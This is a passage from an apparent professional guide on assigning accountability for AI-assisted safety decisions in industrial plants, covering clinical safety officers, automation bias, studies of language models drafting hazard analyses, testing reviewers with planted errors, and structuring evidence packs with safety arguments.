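| What the person signs | The safety documents for a health IT system | Drawings, specifications and reports | The safety policy and a commitment to follow the company's manual |
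| Main power | To withhold approval | To refuse to seal the work | To spend money and assign staff |
| What can happen on failure | Questions about professional registration; loss of compliance status for a supplier | A reprimand, a fine, or loss of the licence | Restriction or loss of the company's approval |

**The Clinical Safety Officer.** In England, the clinical safety standards for health IT are DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, manufacturers must have a Clinical Safety Officer throughout development. The standards require this officer to hold a current professional registration, for example as a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025) describes the effect on clinicians as a "very personal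 sense of jeopardy" when a product's risks look too high.

Besides being registered, the officer must know clinical risk management and should ideally know the clinical field that the system serves, according to Safehand's *The Clinical Safety Officer*. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes work that includes hazard workshops and judging the evidence that each risk has been reduced or accepted.

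The officer is responsible for only part of the decision. According to 8fold Governance, a manufacturer's officer signs off the clinical safety of each release. 8fold Governance's *What is DCB0160?* explains that in a hospital, the officer manages the safety work and top management approves the resulting safety case report. Under the policy of RDaSH, an NHS trust, the chief executive or the director of health informatics must provide sufficient resources, assign competent staff and nominate the officer. A chief executive who nominates an officer but gives them no time for the work can therefore be asked to explain why.

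Time does seem to be the problem. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* reports on a survey of English NHS organisations from early 2025. The 211 that responded used 14,848 digital health technologies, of which 70% had no documented safety assurance and 17% had full assurance. They had one full-time officer each on average, which comes to roughly 70 technologies per officer, or about three working days a year per technology. The actual time is probably less, because most officers also had another job.

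Eleven organisations had made the role part of a senior post, such as chief nurse or associate medical director. The researchers point out that these leaders have the least time for it. An organisation that appoints a senior person for their authority may get someone with less time and practical expertise, so it has to check for authority, time and expertise separately. The survey doesn't show whether officers with more time prevent more harm. It also relied on short written answers, and it left out general practices and adult social care.

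Suppliers and health organisations face different consequences for failure. Under NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, a supplier without an officer cannot get compliance status. Health organisations currently only have to "have regard to" the standards, and BMJ Group reports that nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance. Parliament has since created powers to make such standards binding, including on IT suppliers, and NHS England expects future revisions to use them. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), the catalogue entry for DCB0160, gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date of the consultation on a revision. Focus groups for the review had listed AI governance among the gaps.

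**The engineer in responsible charge.** US states license professional engineers, and the model law of NCEES, the national council of their licensing boards, defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision of the work. The engineer's seal shows that she accepts the work as her own. State rules forbid her to seal plans that someone else prepared without her supervision. An engineer who receives a finished AI design and reads it through once is in a similar position to one who is handed such plans. In Case 24-02, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers accepted the use of AI tools but expected the engineer to check their output thoroughly and remain in responsible charge.

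This model ties the signature to actual involvement in the work, so it suits SIL calculations and trip logic. The law may not require it for the tank, because many states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's plant. The company can still adopt the rule that only someone who set the question and directed the checks may approve an AI draft.

EU rules require an airline to appoint an accountable manager with the authority to ensure that the company can finance and carry out all its activities as the regulations demand. The manager signs for the organisation, while authorised certifying staff judge whether a particular aircraft is fit to fly after maintenance and sign for that. If maintenance staff have too little time for their checks, the manager has the budget to change this. If the manager doesn't, the aviation authority can restrict or withdraw the company's approval.

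A plant needs signatures from both the supervisor and someone who controls a budget, because the supervisor can answer for an eight-hour bypass but not for how many people work the night shift.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Even with good appointments, many people contribute to an AI-supported decision. The supplier trained the model, a contractor wrote its instructions, a planner connected it to the maintenance database, technicians typed the work orders, a safety engineer approved the tool and the supervisor approved the bypass. In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is difficult even in principle to determine who is responsible, and some escape blame while others take too much.

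A related difficulty is that some contributions are tiny. One blank field in a work order makes practically no difference to a forecast, but if hundreds of technicians leave fields blank for years, the forecast may be useless. It makes more sense to ask why the form allows blanks than to look for a guilty technician.

The responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004, can arise even when few people are involved. It occurs when a learning system does something harmful that its developers couldn't predict and its users couldn't control, so nobody can fairly take responsibility for it. Ryan and colleagues name two features of AI that make such gaps worse. It is hard to ensure that a component behaves safely when nobody can see how it works, and it is hard to define exactly the conditions for which it is suitable.

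Munch and colleagues argued in 2023 that a gap can have advantages, since it avoids unfair blame and relieves people of difficult decisions. Ryan and colleagues reject the conclusion that the gaps should be left alone, and want to close them so that people don't face unfair blame and organisations can learn from mistakes. Their view seems right for functional safety, because if nobody has to explain why the trip was out of service, the next bypass will probably have the same weakness.

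A person can refuse an advisory tool's recommendation, so the gap is narrower than for AI that acts by itself, but it still exists. The supervisor can explain why he accepted the recommendation, but perhaps nobody can explain why the model failed to account for the second gauge. Someone can still answer for using a tool with that weakness, provided the company named that person when it introduced the tool.

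Outsourcing involves more parties, but the same questions still have to be answered. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, distinguish the place where people start and route the work from the place where evidence, review and sign-off remain. An AI agent can easily move the work to another company, but responsibility often can't move with it, particularly if checking the result is expensive. A plant that buys its hazard list from an AI service therefore still needs its own engineer to answer for the list.

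Hydari and Muzaffar also describe "rule debt", which builds up when an organisation's rules move into informal instructions for an AI agent. For example, a contractor might tell the bypass tool to treat a gauge as healthy if someone calibrated it within the last two years. This is a safety rule, but it has no owner, version history or test, and nobody has compared it with the plant's procedure. The remedy is to list such instructions and give each one an owner. Hydari and Muzaffar offer a theory with illustrations, not measurements, so it isn't known how common the problem is.

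### What a responsibility diagram adds

Companies usually document responsibilities in a RACI table, which lists tasks and marks who is responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. Ryan and colleagues consider this too coarse for a complex AI supply chain and draw diagrams instead. The diagrams have symbols for people, institutions and AI systems; boxes for decisions, actions and omissions; and document symbols for things such as databases. Labelled arrows show who has which type of responsibility, who uses what and who is subordinate to whom.

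The engineers draw each diagram twice, and the first version shows the plan. For the second, they apply guidewords such as "late", "part of" or "incorrect" to the boxes, as in a conventional hazard study, and work out how each failure would change the responsibilities.

One of their examples is an AI tool for patients with type 2 diabetes. During a consultation, it predicts whether the patient has a high or low risk of a related condition or event, such as a heart attack, over the next six months. The clinician may disregard the prediction. The developers trained the tool on existing patient records, in which patients from less deprived areas outnumbered those from highly deprived areas by 20 to 1. About 15% of the data was missing for the highly deprived group, compared with about 5% for the others. The predictions may therefore be worse for patients from highly deprived areas, who have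 less access to care.

A simple assignment table for this tool could have a name in every row and still miss the problem:

| Task | Who has it | What the diagram adds |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping patient records | Clinical staff | The developer reuses the records for training, but nobody collects them for that purpose |
| Training and testing the AI | AI developer | Missing data reaches this task, and no task exists to compensate for it |
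| Predicting the risk | The AI tool | The tool can be a cause of harm but can't answer for it |
| Deciding on treatment | Clinician | A prediction that is the opposite of the truth may reach the clinician, who answers for the treatment |

The gap lies between the first two rows. The clinical staff kept records for patient care, perhaps adequately, and the developer used the records that existed. Each did the assigned task, but nobody was responsible for whether the records were good enough to train an AI. A table of tasks can't easily show this gap because it doesn't show how the database passes from one task to the next.

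Ryan and colleagues respond by adding a task, "compensation for bias", and giving it to the developer, who has the skills to estimate missing values. They then apply the guidewords to this task too. If the developer completes only part of it, she is answerable for insufficient training of the tool. But estimated values can't fully replace measurements that nobody took, so she may have a good justification if she reduced the risk as far as possible and disclosed the remaining risk.

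The clinician would still answer for a wrong treatment and could become a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for an AI output he didn't create. But the diagram shows him that the prediction is less reliable for highly deprived patients, so he has a reason to question it and can justify overruling it.

The same reasoning applies to the valve test. Technicians write work orders to obtain parts and close jobs. If an AI tool uses them to forecast the valve's condition, a diagram would show the work orders flowing into the forecast with nobody responsible for whether they suit that use. The plant could ask its reliability engineer to compare a sample of work orders with the workshop's own notes before anyone relies on the forecasts. Each type of decision needs only one diagram, with a new one only if the tool, its data or the organisation changes.

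The method is still largely untested. The failures in the diabetes example are hypothetical. Experts gave positive initial feedback, but no one has formally studied the method with industrial practitioners or tried it on a real safety case. Ryan and colleagues have no criteria yet for deciding when a contribution is large enough to make someone answerable. The people who draw the diagram have to judge this, and they may overlook a contributor, just as people who draw up a table can.

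### One name or several

There is a good case for having one person approve each decision. The supervisor knows before he signs that he will have to answer for it, the operator knows whom to call if the gauge fails, and nobody can assume that a colleague has thought the decision through. The danger is that people stop looking for causes once they have someone to blame. If the company replaces the supervisor after an overflow, it may leave the tool, its data and the understaffed night shift unchanged.

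Adding a second approver helps less than it seems to, because each person may rely on the other to catch mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that one careful supervisor catches 80% of wrong recommendations. If two people sign and each relies a little on the other, each may catch only 50%. Even if their misses are unrelated, together they miss 25% (0.5 × 0.5), compared with 20% for the supervisor alone. In this example, the second signature helps only if each person catches more than about 55%. It is better to give the second person a different task, such as measuring the tank level by hand, with its own entry in the record.

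Making only the company accountable avoids scapegoats and places the duty on the party with the money. It also suits causes that no individual controls, such as the design of the work-order form. But a person still has to explain, on the company's behalf, the reasoning behind a decision made at 22:00. Ryan and colleagues treat institutions as answerable too, but point out that an institution without named individuals recreates the problem of many hands.

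Individual and corporate accountability therefore work best together, with one person for each question and the company accountable for the whole. For the bypass, the questions could go to these people:

- **Shift supervisor:** why he allowed the bypass, and why for eight hours
- **Operator and technician:** what they measured and did during the work
- **Safety engineer:** why staff may use the AI tool for bypasses, and who approved its instructions
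- **Maintenance manager:** whether the data that the tool reads is complete and current
- **Plant manager:** whether the supervisor had the staff, the time and the freedom to refuse

The plant manager should check this list when she appoints the supervisor. If a question has no name beside it, she should answer it herself until she finds someone who meets the conditions.

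## Making the human review effective

Even a shift supervisor who meets every condition for a fair appointment may approve a twelve-hour bypass because the summary page shows a green mark, as it did the last thirty times. His signature proves only that someone with the right authority accepted the recommendation, not that it was correct, a distinction Tan also makes. To learn more, the company has to examine how he reviewed the recommendation.

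### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws in software, summarises the two kinds of error that result. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the tool didn't flag. If the tool relies on an outdated gauge reading and the supervisor agrees to twelve hours, he makes an error of commission. If the summary leaves out a 02:00 delivery that will fill the tank faster, and he doesn't think of it either, he makes an error of omission.

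The classic account of automation bias is Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, which explains the bias by how people divide their attention. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the review shows that people skip their own checks most often when they have a lot to think about. Tan's summary adds that the bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training alone doesn't prevent the errors. Reminding supervisors to stay alert is therefore unlikely to achieve much.

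Later work suggests that automation bias is weaker among experts doing familiar tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online participants on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies with experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias, and the four that found none also used experts on familiar tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists medical diagnosis among the areas with evidence of automation bias, and notes that the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and accountability.

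Bansal and colleagues found that explanations encourage acceptance, but this finding also needs correcting. *Trusting the Tool* reports later research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easy compared with working it out alone. The statement "The second gauge is in good condition" gives the supervisor nothing to check, but he can check a calibration date in ten seconds if it comes with a link to the certificate.

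### How often experts give way

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI estimate. The relevant judgement was whether the share was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts switched sides to agree with the AI only 67 times. They corrected their own mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38.

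The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, or 38 of 560 assessments. This understates how often experts accepted wrong advice, because the 560 include every assessment in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If the AI contradicted a correct expert 100 times, for example, the experts would have accepted the wrong advice in 38% of those cases. A plant that wants to know how well its reviewers resist wrong advice should count only the cases in which the advice was wrong.

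The experts didn't defer to the AI more often under time pressure, but when they did, their results were further from the truth. After filtering, too little data remained for the planned statistical tests, so the analysis is only descriptive.

Professionals can also do worse with AI than without it. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants. On tasks beyond the AI's abilities, its assistance lowered their performance by 19 percentage points, presumably because the consultants couldn't easily tell which tasks those were.

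### The liability sink

Sometimes a reviewer accepts a wrong output because he had no real way to check it. Lawton and colleagues (2024), whose work Ryan and colleagues describe, call him a liability sink if he then takes the blame. In their example, a clinician may follow a decision support tool too readily or ignore it, and either way could be held answerable or legally liable for what the AI produced.

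A company creates a liability sink when it counts a signature as a safeguard without asking what the signer could have found. It can test this by taking an old recommendation that turned out to be wrong and asking whether a careful person with the same screen, sources and time could have found the error. If not, the supervisor's review gave no protection against that error, and the company should ask the safety engineer why staff are allowed to use the tool for this decision.

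Ryan and colleagues also mention a proposal that AI should give clinicians information instead of decisions. The bypass tool could show the gauge's calibration date, the expected deliveries and the night's staffing without suggesting a number of hours for the supervisor to copy. He could still miss whatever the tool left out, so this approach reduces errors of commission more than errors of omission.

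### Language models in hazard analysis

An AI-drafted hazard analysis is hard to review because it can be long, plausible and incomplete at the same time. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a plant drawing with prompts such as "more flow" and asks what could go wrong. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, had four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, do this from one drawing. All four models' worksheets scored over 86% on a standard measure of similarity to an expert's, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even if 37% of those were valid, a reviewer would have to strike out about 21. The safeguards were mostly procedures, which for the tank would mean more people watching gauges and fewer automatic trips.

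Results are also mixed for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that looks for control actions that would be unsafe in a given situation. Siddique cites a 2024 study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found weaknesses in both ChatGPT and Gemini when used alone. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar conclusion about ChatGPT without human intervention, although the later journal version adds that a careful design could outperform human experts.

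The largest test comes from the car industry. Wu, Wang and colleagues (*SAFARI*, 2026) collected 3,000 cases from industrial hazard workshops, all about a vehicle producing drive force when it shouldn't. For each case, engineers had rated how often the situation occurs, how severe the harm would be and how well people could avoid it. A fixed table turns these ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, or "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough.

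The nine models, including GPT-5.5, usually identified the right people at risk. They described how the hazard arises poorly, with a best score of 0.2 out of 1. Their descriptions typically left out the bend, slippery surface or poor visibility that made the situation dangerous.

The models' ratings were worse than the text might suggest. The best model scored 0.261 for the ASIL on a measure where 1 is perfect and every level counts equally. A handful of simple rules scored 0.171 and beat five of the eighteen combinations of model and prompt. The models made the dangerous mistake of rating a real hazard as QM in 14.9% of the cases that engineers had rated A to C. This rose to 41.0% when the prompt asked for written reasoning first, though a reviewer would probably find the version with reasoning more convincing. The test covers a single malfunction and newer models may do better, but the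 results are a strong reason not to let a model propose a SIL before a person has worked one out.

An AI can also overlook a dangerous combination of facts that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) tested five models on sensor readings. They almost always detected a single sensor exceeding its limit. In each of 20 scenarios, however, they rarely or never gave a warning when several sensors were high together but each was below its limit. Domain experts had not yet validated some of the reference answers. For the tank, a level slightly above normal, a slightly fast inflow and a slightly late calibration might together justify refusing the bypass.

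The models look much better when they add to expert work. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) studied software that plans radiation treatment. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each step can fail and scores them. Experts had already analysed this software twice. Team members then asked four models for failures the earlier work had missed and received 190 suggestions. They discarded 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new ones.

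The team scored these 79 failures without looking at the models' scores. A risk score multiplies severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, each rated from 1 to 10. The team's average was 36 and the models' was 110, so a manager who sorted the list by the models' scores would have set quite different priorities. The highest-scoring new failure, at 360, was users skipping a quality check because they assume the software has already done it, followed by "Responsibility silently deferred to others". Nair and colleagues had no comparison group, so a third session without AI might also have found new failures.

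Two studies in which experts reviewed ChatGPT's output do not show whether reviewers catch a model's errors. *Clever Hans in the Loop?* (Iyenghar, 2025) reports complete agreement with the correct analysis in four machinery cases after an expert had given ChatGPT feedback. Because the correct analyses already existed, the result shows that someone can steer a model towards a known answer, not that a reviewer would notice a missing hazard when nobody knows the answer. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (Collier, Gruss and Abrahams), safety professionals judged ChatGPT 3.5 output from 2023. They preferred its brainstorming to its guidance, but their ratings don't measure whether they detected its errors.

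None of these studies gave safety engineers AI drafts with hidden errors and counted how many errors the engineers found. In March 2026, Siddique called for controlled studies with safety engineers. For now, a company has to rely on evidence about review from medicine and office work, and should measure how well its own reviewers find errors.

### A review procedure

The following procedure suits decisions that need a standard or full record. It takes perhaps twenty minutes for a bypass and several days for a hazard list.

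1. Write down your own answer and your main concerns before opening the AI's recommendation.
2. Spend a fixed part of the time looking for what the recommendation leaves out.
3. Open the sources of the facts on which the answer depends.
4. Have a second person carry out a different check without knowing your conclusion.
5. If you accept the recommendation, write down why, with at least one fact that you checked.
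6. Stop at the agreed number of reviews. The rest wait, or staff decide them without AI.

Siddique offers a calculation in favour of **deciding first**. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85% of the relevant hazards and an AI tool finds 65%. If the engineer starts from the tool's list, four effects make her less likely to find what it missed. The list narrows her idea of what counts as a hazard (Siddique assumes a factor of 0.8), most of her effort goes into checking the entries (0.3), she drops some of her own findings because the tool didn't have them (0.7), and managers shorten the schedule (0.6). The product is about 0.1, so the two together find

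0.65 + 0.35 × 0.1 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

That is well below the 85% she would find alone. If she makes her own list first and then asks the tool for additions, the combined list covers about 90%.

The conclusion depends on the four factors, which Siddique chose for illustration and did not measure. With only the first effect, starting from the tool's list would give 89%, better than working alone. The experimental support is more modest. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance, but the pathologists also decided first and still gave up 38 correct judgements. A written first answer mainly makes a change of mind visible, so the supervisor should have to explain any change. Likewise, nobody should delete a hazard from the engineer's list just because the tool didn't find it.

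For a bypass, the supervisor need only write two lines, such as "Eight hours at most. Worried about the gauge and about staffing after 06:00." The software can hide the AI's recommendation until he has saved them. He could type anything to get past this screen, but empty phrases would be visible in the records.

**Looking for omissions** needs its own time because checking what is on the page feels more productive. Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on it. The search has no natural end, so a short list of questions helps. Reviewers can ask what has changed since the last similar decision, what people on site know that isn't recorded in any system, and which readings are all a little worse than usual. The car and sensor studies suggest that context and combinations deserve the most attention.

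This search is still necessary when a tool withholds uncertain predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested such a tool with clinicians. Withholding uncertain predictions reduced the harm overall, but clinicians missed more problems (false negatives), perhaps because they took the lack of a prediction as reassurance. The bypass tool should therefore display "not assessed" where it has no answer, and the supervisor should check each item marked this way.

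**Source checks** work best on the few facts that would change the decision. The supervisor would refuse the bypass if the second gauge were faulty, so he checks the calibration certificate before the sensor's part number. These checks require links from each statement to its origin, and Fraunhofer IKS's *From "ChatGPT, list hazards" to reliable hazard identification* warns that the output of a simple request for hazards is often hard to trace. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* lists lost links between hazards and the losses they could cause as a danger in its own right, because without them reviewers can't see gaps in coverage. Even perfect links only help reviewers check statements that the tool made.

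**A second reviewer** is useful because competent people differ. In the SAFARI project, two functional-safety engineers reviewed each case separately after training on the same definitions, and agreed on about 90% of the annotations. A senior engineer settled the rest. Disagreement on one annotation in ten is enough to justify a second review, but only if the second reviewer hasn't seen the first answer. Otherwise, the second review encourages the silently deferred responsibility that Nair and colleagues' models described. A second reviewer also costs another salary, so a plant might reserve a full second analysis for hazard lists and SIL assignments and use a separate measurement for bypasses.

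**A recorded reason** for every decision means that the supervisor has to justify acceptance as well as refusal. If only refusals need a reason and accepting takes one click, accepting is the easier choice at the end of a long shift. The evidence is indirect, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions accountability only as one influence on automation bias. People can also write a convincing reason for a decision they made without thinking, or have the AI write it. Requiring a specific fact makes this harder. For example, the supervisor can only know that "gauge and manual measurement differ by 1 cm" if somebody measured.

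**A limit on workload** follows from the finding that people check less when they have more to think about. The company should set the limit from timed reviews and reset it when the mix of cases changes. For example, if a calibrated gate accepts the easy work orders, reviewers receive only the hard ones, and the old hourly limit is too high. Siddique describes how managers tend to do the opposite. They see the tool finish a draft in minutes and shorten the schedule from 40 hours to 24, then shorten it again because the missing hazards don't show in the result.

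A limit on reviews can create a hazard by delaying decisions. If the maintenance manager's queue is full, a recommendation to test a valve earlier may wait for weeks. Recommendations that would make the plant safer should therefore be reviewed first, and a valve should be tested on its existing date unless someone has approved a later one.

### Measuring review with planted errors

A company can check how well its review works by having someone other than the reviewers insert known mistakes into AI outputs and count how many the reviewers find. This tests the reviewers, unlike the labelled samples for a statistical gate, which test the tool.

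Suppose the reviewers find 17 of 20, or 85%. With so few errors, luck plays a large part. The exact 95% interval shows which true detection rates are reasonably compatible with the result. Its lower end is the rate p at which reviewers would find 17 or more only 2.5% of the time:

1140p^17(1 − p)^3 + 190p^18(1 − p)^2 + 20p^19(1 − p) + p^20 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.62

The upper end is about 97%, the rate at which they would find 17 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The result is therefore a range from 62% to 97%.

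If the tool is wrong in 5% of its recommendations, reviewers who detect 97% of the errors let through about one wrong recommendation in 670 decisions, while reviewers who detect 62% let through about one in 53. Finding 85 of 100 errors would narrow the interval from 62–97% to 76–91%. Even finding all 20 of 20 errors is compatible with a true detection rate of 83%.

The formula assumes that each error is an independent trial with the same chance of detection. Twenty errors in one document reviewed by one tired person don't meet this assumption, so the real uncertainty is larger.

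The planted errors should include omissions. Suppose ten of the 20 were wrong values and ten were hazards deleted from the list, and the reviewers found all ten wrong values but only seven of the deletions. They would have found 85% of the errors overall but only 70% of the deletions, the more dangerous kind, with an interval from about 35% to 93% for that lower rate. The company should also count how often reviewers reject correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejects everything finds every planted error.

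The best errors to plant are ones the tool has made before. Invented errors tend to be too obvious, which makes the measured detection rate too high. Staff should know that the company plants errors, but not when. Knowing this may make them more careful than usual, which is good for their everyday reviews but also raises the measured rate.

Errors planted to test reviewers must not reach the operating plant. For bypass decisions, the company should run these tests on copies of old cases in a training system, because a live decision leaves no time to remove an error. For a hazard list, a coordinator can plant errors in the draft, keep a sealed list of them, and remove them all before anyone approves the document. The company should mark the altered draft as a test in its records, or an investigator may later mistake it for the AI tool's real output.

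The results are for improving the review, not for ranking reviewers. A reviewer who finds 14 of 20 errors may be as good as one who finds 17, since the 95% confidence interval for 14 runs from 46% to 88%. If low scores affect pay, reviewers will also soon tell each other where the errors are.

### Warning signs in the records

Between tests, the decision records can show that reviews may have become a formality. None of the following patterns proves it.

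| Pattern | What may be wrong | Innocent cause | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept nearly everything | They no longer check | The tool is good at this task, or staff only ask it about routine cases | Have someone review a sample again without seeing the AI's answer |
| Reviews take seconds | Nobody opened the sources | The reviewer read the material in a meeting, and the software timed only the final page | Ask where the review took place and look for notes or measurements from it |
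| The same reason appears again and again | People copy the last record | The cases are alike, and the procedure prescribes the wording | See whether the facts in the records differ, such as the gauge readings |

An acceptance rate is better evidence about a reviewer when it covers more decisions. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, the probability that 30 recommendations in a row are all right is 0.95^30, or about 21%, so a reviewer who accepted all 30 unchanged may have had nothing to correct. For 200 recommendations, the probability is about 0.004%, so a reviewer who accepted all of them almost certainly accepted a wrong one. This calculation requires an estimate of the tool's error rate that doesn't come from the reviewers.

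The opposite pattern, in which reviewers reject nearly every recommendation, also deserves a look. The tool may be poor, or the reviewers may have stopped reading its recommendations after too many false alarms. *Trusting the Tool* calls this disuse. In that case the company pays for advice that nobody considers, and a correct warning about the second gauge would go unread.

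## How to structure the evidence pack

The evidence pack should let an assessor read the decision first, then the reasoning, then the evidence for any step she doubts. By the time the tank's engineers are ready to accept an AI-drafted hazard list, they have the assistant's draft, their own list, notes from several days of review and perhaps the results of a test with planted errors. An assessor who receives all this in one folder could need a day to find out what the company decided.

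### The eight parts

| Part | What it contains | For the tank's hazard list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision statement | The decision, approver, date, main reasons, worst known weakness and number of open issues, on one page | Accept revision 4 as the basis for specifying the safety functions |
| 2. Scope and configuration | The equipment, drawings and document versions that the decision covers, and what it leaves out | Tank, inlet line and pump on drawing revision 9, without the fire-water system |
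| 3. Argument | The claims, the reasons linking them to the evidence, and the doubts that people raised | Why the list is accurate, complete enough and about the right plant |
| 4. Evidence index | One entry for each item of evidence | Eleven entries |
| 5. AI contribution | The tool and model version, what it drafted, what information it lacked, and what people kept | 26 suggested hazards, of which the engineers kept 20; no access to maintenance records |
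| 6. Responsibility and approvals | Who answers for which question and with what authority, with the responsibility diagram if there is one | Safety manager for accepting the list, operations engineer for the drawing |
| 7. Open issues and dissent | Unanswered doubts and objections, each with an owner and a date | Hazards that both the team and the assistant may have missed |
| 8. Conditions and expiry | What has to stay true, what reopens the decision, and when it lapses | Another site's operators review the list before commissioning; lapses after twelve months |

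The decision statement has to fit on one page because many readers will stop there. A writer who wants approval is tempted to leave the worst weakness for page forty, so it belongs on this page. For the hazard list, the statement might read:

> The safety manager accepted revision 4 of the tank's hazard list on 12 November as the basis for specifying safety functions. An AI assistant drafted part of the list. A team prepared its own list first, and two engineers reviewed every entry. The main weakness is that the team and the assistant may have missed the same hazard. The company must close one open issue before commissioning.

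The decision records go into the pack as evidence. Copying their contents into the other parts would give the company two versions to keep consistent. An expiry date is useful even when a record lists events that should reopen the decision, because people might miss those events.

### The evidence index

Each item of evidence gets an entry like this one:

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | E-07 |
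| Title and location | Comparison of the team's hazard list with the assistant's; document archive, tank project |
| Version | 2, dated 9 November |
| Owner | Process engineer, by name |
| Hash (SHA-256) | 7c1e90…b42f, shortened here |
| Claim supported | G3: no hazard that could kill or seriously injure someone is missing |
| Known weakness | Both lists started from the same drawing, so an error in the drawing would affect both |

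The evidence itself can stay where it is. Ministry of Defence (2007) guidance on British military safety cases allows factual, historical, analytical, test and judgemental information to be kept in different places, provided people can trace it. The hash lets the assessor confirm that the file she opens is the one the approver relied on.

The owner of each item fills in its known weakness because they usually know the item best, and an owner who writes "none" should give a reason. Sorting the index by claim shows which claims have no evidence and which items support no claim and can be removed from the pack. Each entry should cite specific pages or rows, since a reference to "the hazard log" could leave the assessor searching several hundred lines.

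### A small argument

The index shows which evidence goes with which claim, and the argument gives the reasons that evidence is sufficient. In their safety-argument templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues at the consultancy Adelard (2021) define a claim as an assertion about a property of a system, evidence as the factual basis, and an argument as the reasoning that justifies the claim from the evidence. A claim asserted without justification is an assumption, and the pack should label it as one.

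Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing such arguments as a diagram. It calls claims goals and uses a different shape for each kind of element. The argument for accepting the hazard list would have these elements:

| Label | Element and shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal, rectangle | Hazard list revision 4 is a good enough basis for specifying the tank's safety functions |
| C1 | Context, rounded rectangle | Tank, inlet line and pump as shown on drawing revision 9 |
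| A1 | Assumption, oval marked A | The pipeline's maximum flow stays as it is today |
| S1 | Strategy, parallelogram | Consider each way in which a hazard list can be wrong |
| J1 | Justification, oval marked J | A list can include a false hazard, omit a real one or describe a different plant |
| G2 | Goal under S1 | Every hazard on the list could happen at this tank |
| G3 | Goal under S1 | No hazard that could kill or seriously injure someone is missing |
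| G4 | Goal under S1 | The drawing matches the tank as built |
| Sn1 | Solution under G2, circle | E-05: separate reviews of every entry by two engineers |
| Sn2 | Solution under G3, circle | E-07: comparison of the two lists |
| Sn3 | Solution under G3, circle | E-08: software check that every pipe and every standard prompt has an entry |
| Sn4 | Solution under G4, circle | E-03: site inspection against the drawing |

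Arrows run from each goal down to whatever supports it, and a small diamond under a goal means nobody has developed its support yet. For an argument this short, the table works as well as a diagram and is easier to search.

Adelard's templates limit the steps in an argument to five types, which Bloomfield and colleagues call blocks. Four of them occur in this example. Concretion replaces the vague "good enough" with something precise, and decomposition splits G1 into three goals. Substitution occurs where the team studied a drawing in place of the tank, which is valid only if G4 is true. Evidence incorporation connects an item such as E-05 to the goal it supports. The fifth block, calculation or proof, would appear in an argument about the trip's probability of failure.

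Each step also needs a side claim explaining why it is valid. J1 does this for the split into three goals. If a list could be wrong in a fourth way, such as describing a real hazard too vaguely for anyone to specify a safety function for it, G1 could be false even if the evidence for G2, G3 and G4 were sound.

G3 is the hardest goal to support, because the engineers have to show that something isn't there. The two lists allow a rough estimate. Suppose the team found 24 valid hazards and the assistant 20, with 16 on both lists. The assistant therefore found two thirds of the team's hazards. If it also found two thirds of all the hazards there are, the total is

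24 × 20 / 16 = 30

The two lists together contain 28 hazards, so about two are missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. With such small numbers, this estimate could easily be wrong by two in either direction. It will also tend to be too low if some hazards are easy for everyone to find and others are hard, which is likely.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. Bloomfield and colleagues separate rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of a claim, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. Their templates belong to a wider approach called Assurance 2.0, on which Robin Bloomfield works with the computer scientist John Rushby. The hazard list might have three defeaters:

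| Defeater | Kind | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision 3 has no entry for the delivery of the wrong liquid | Rebutting, against G3 | The team added the hazard in revision 4 | Answered |
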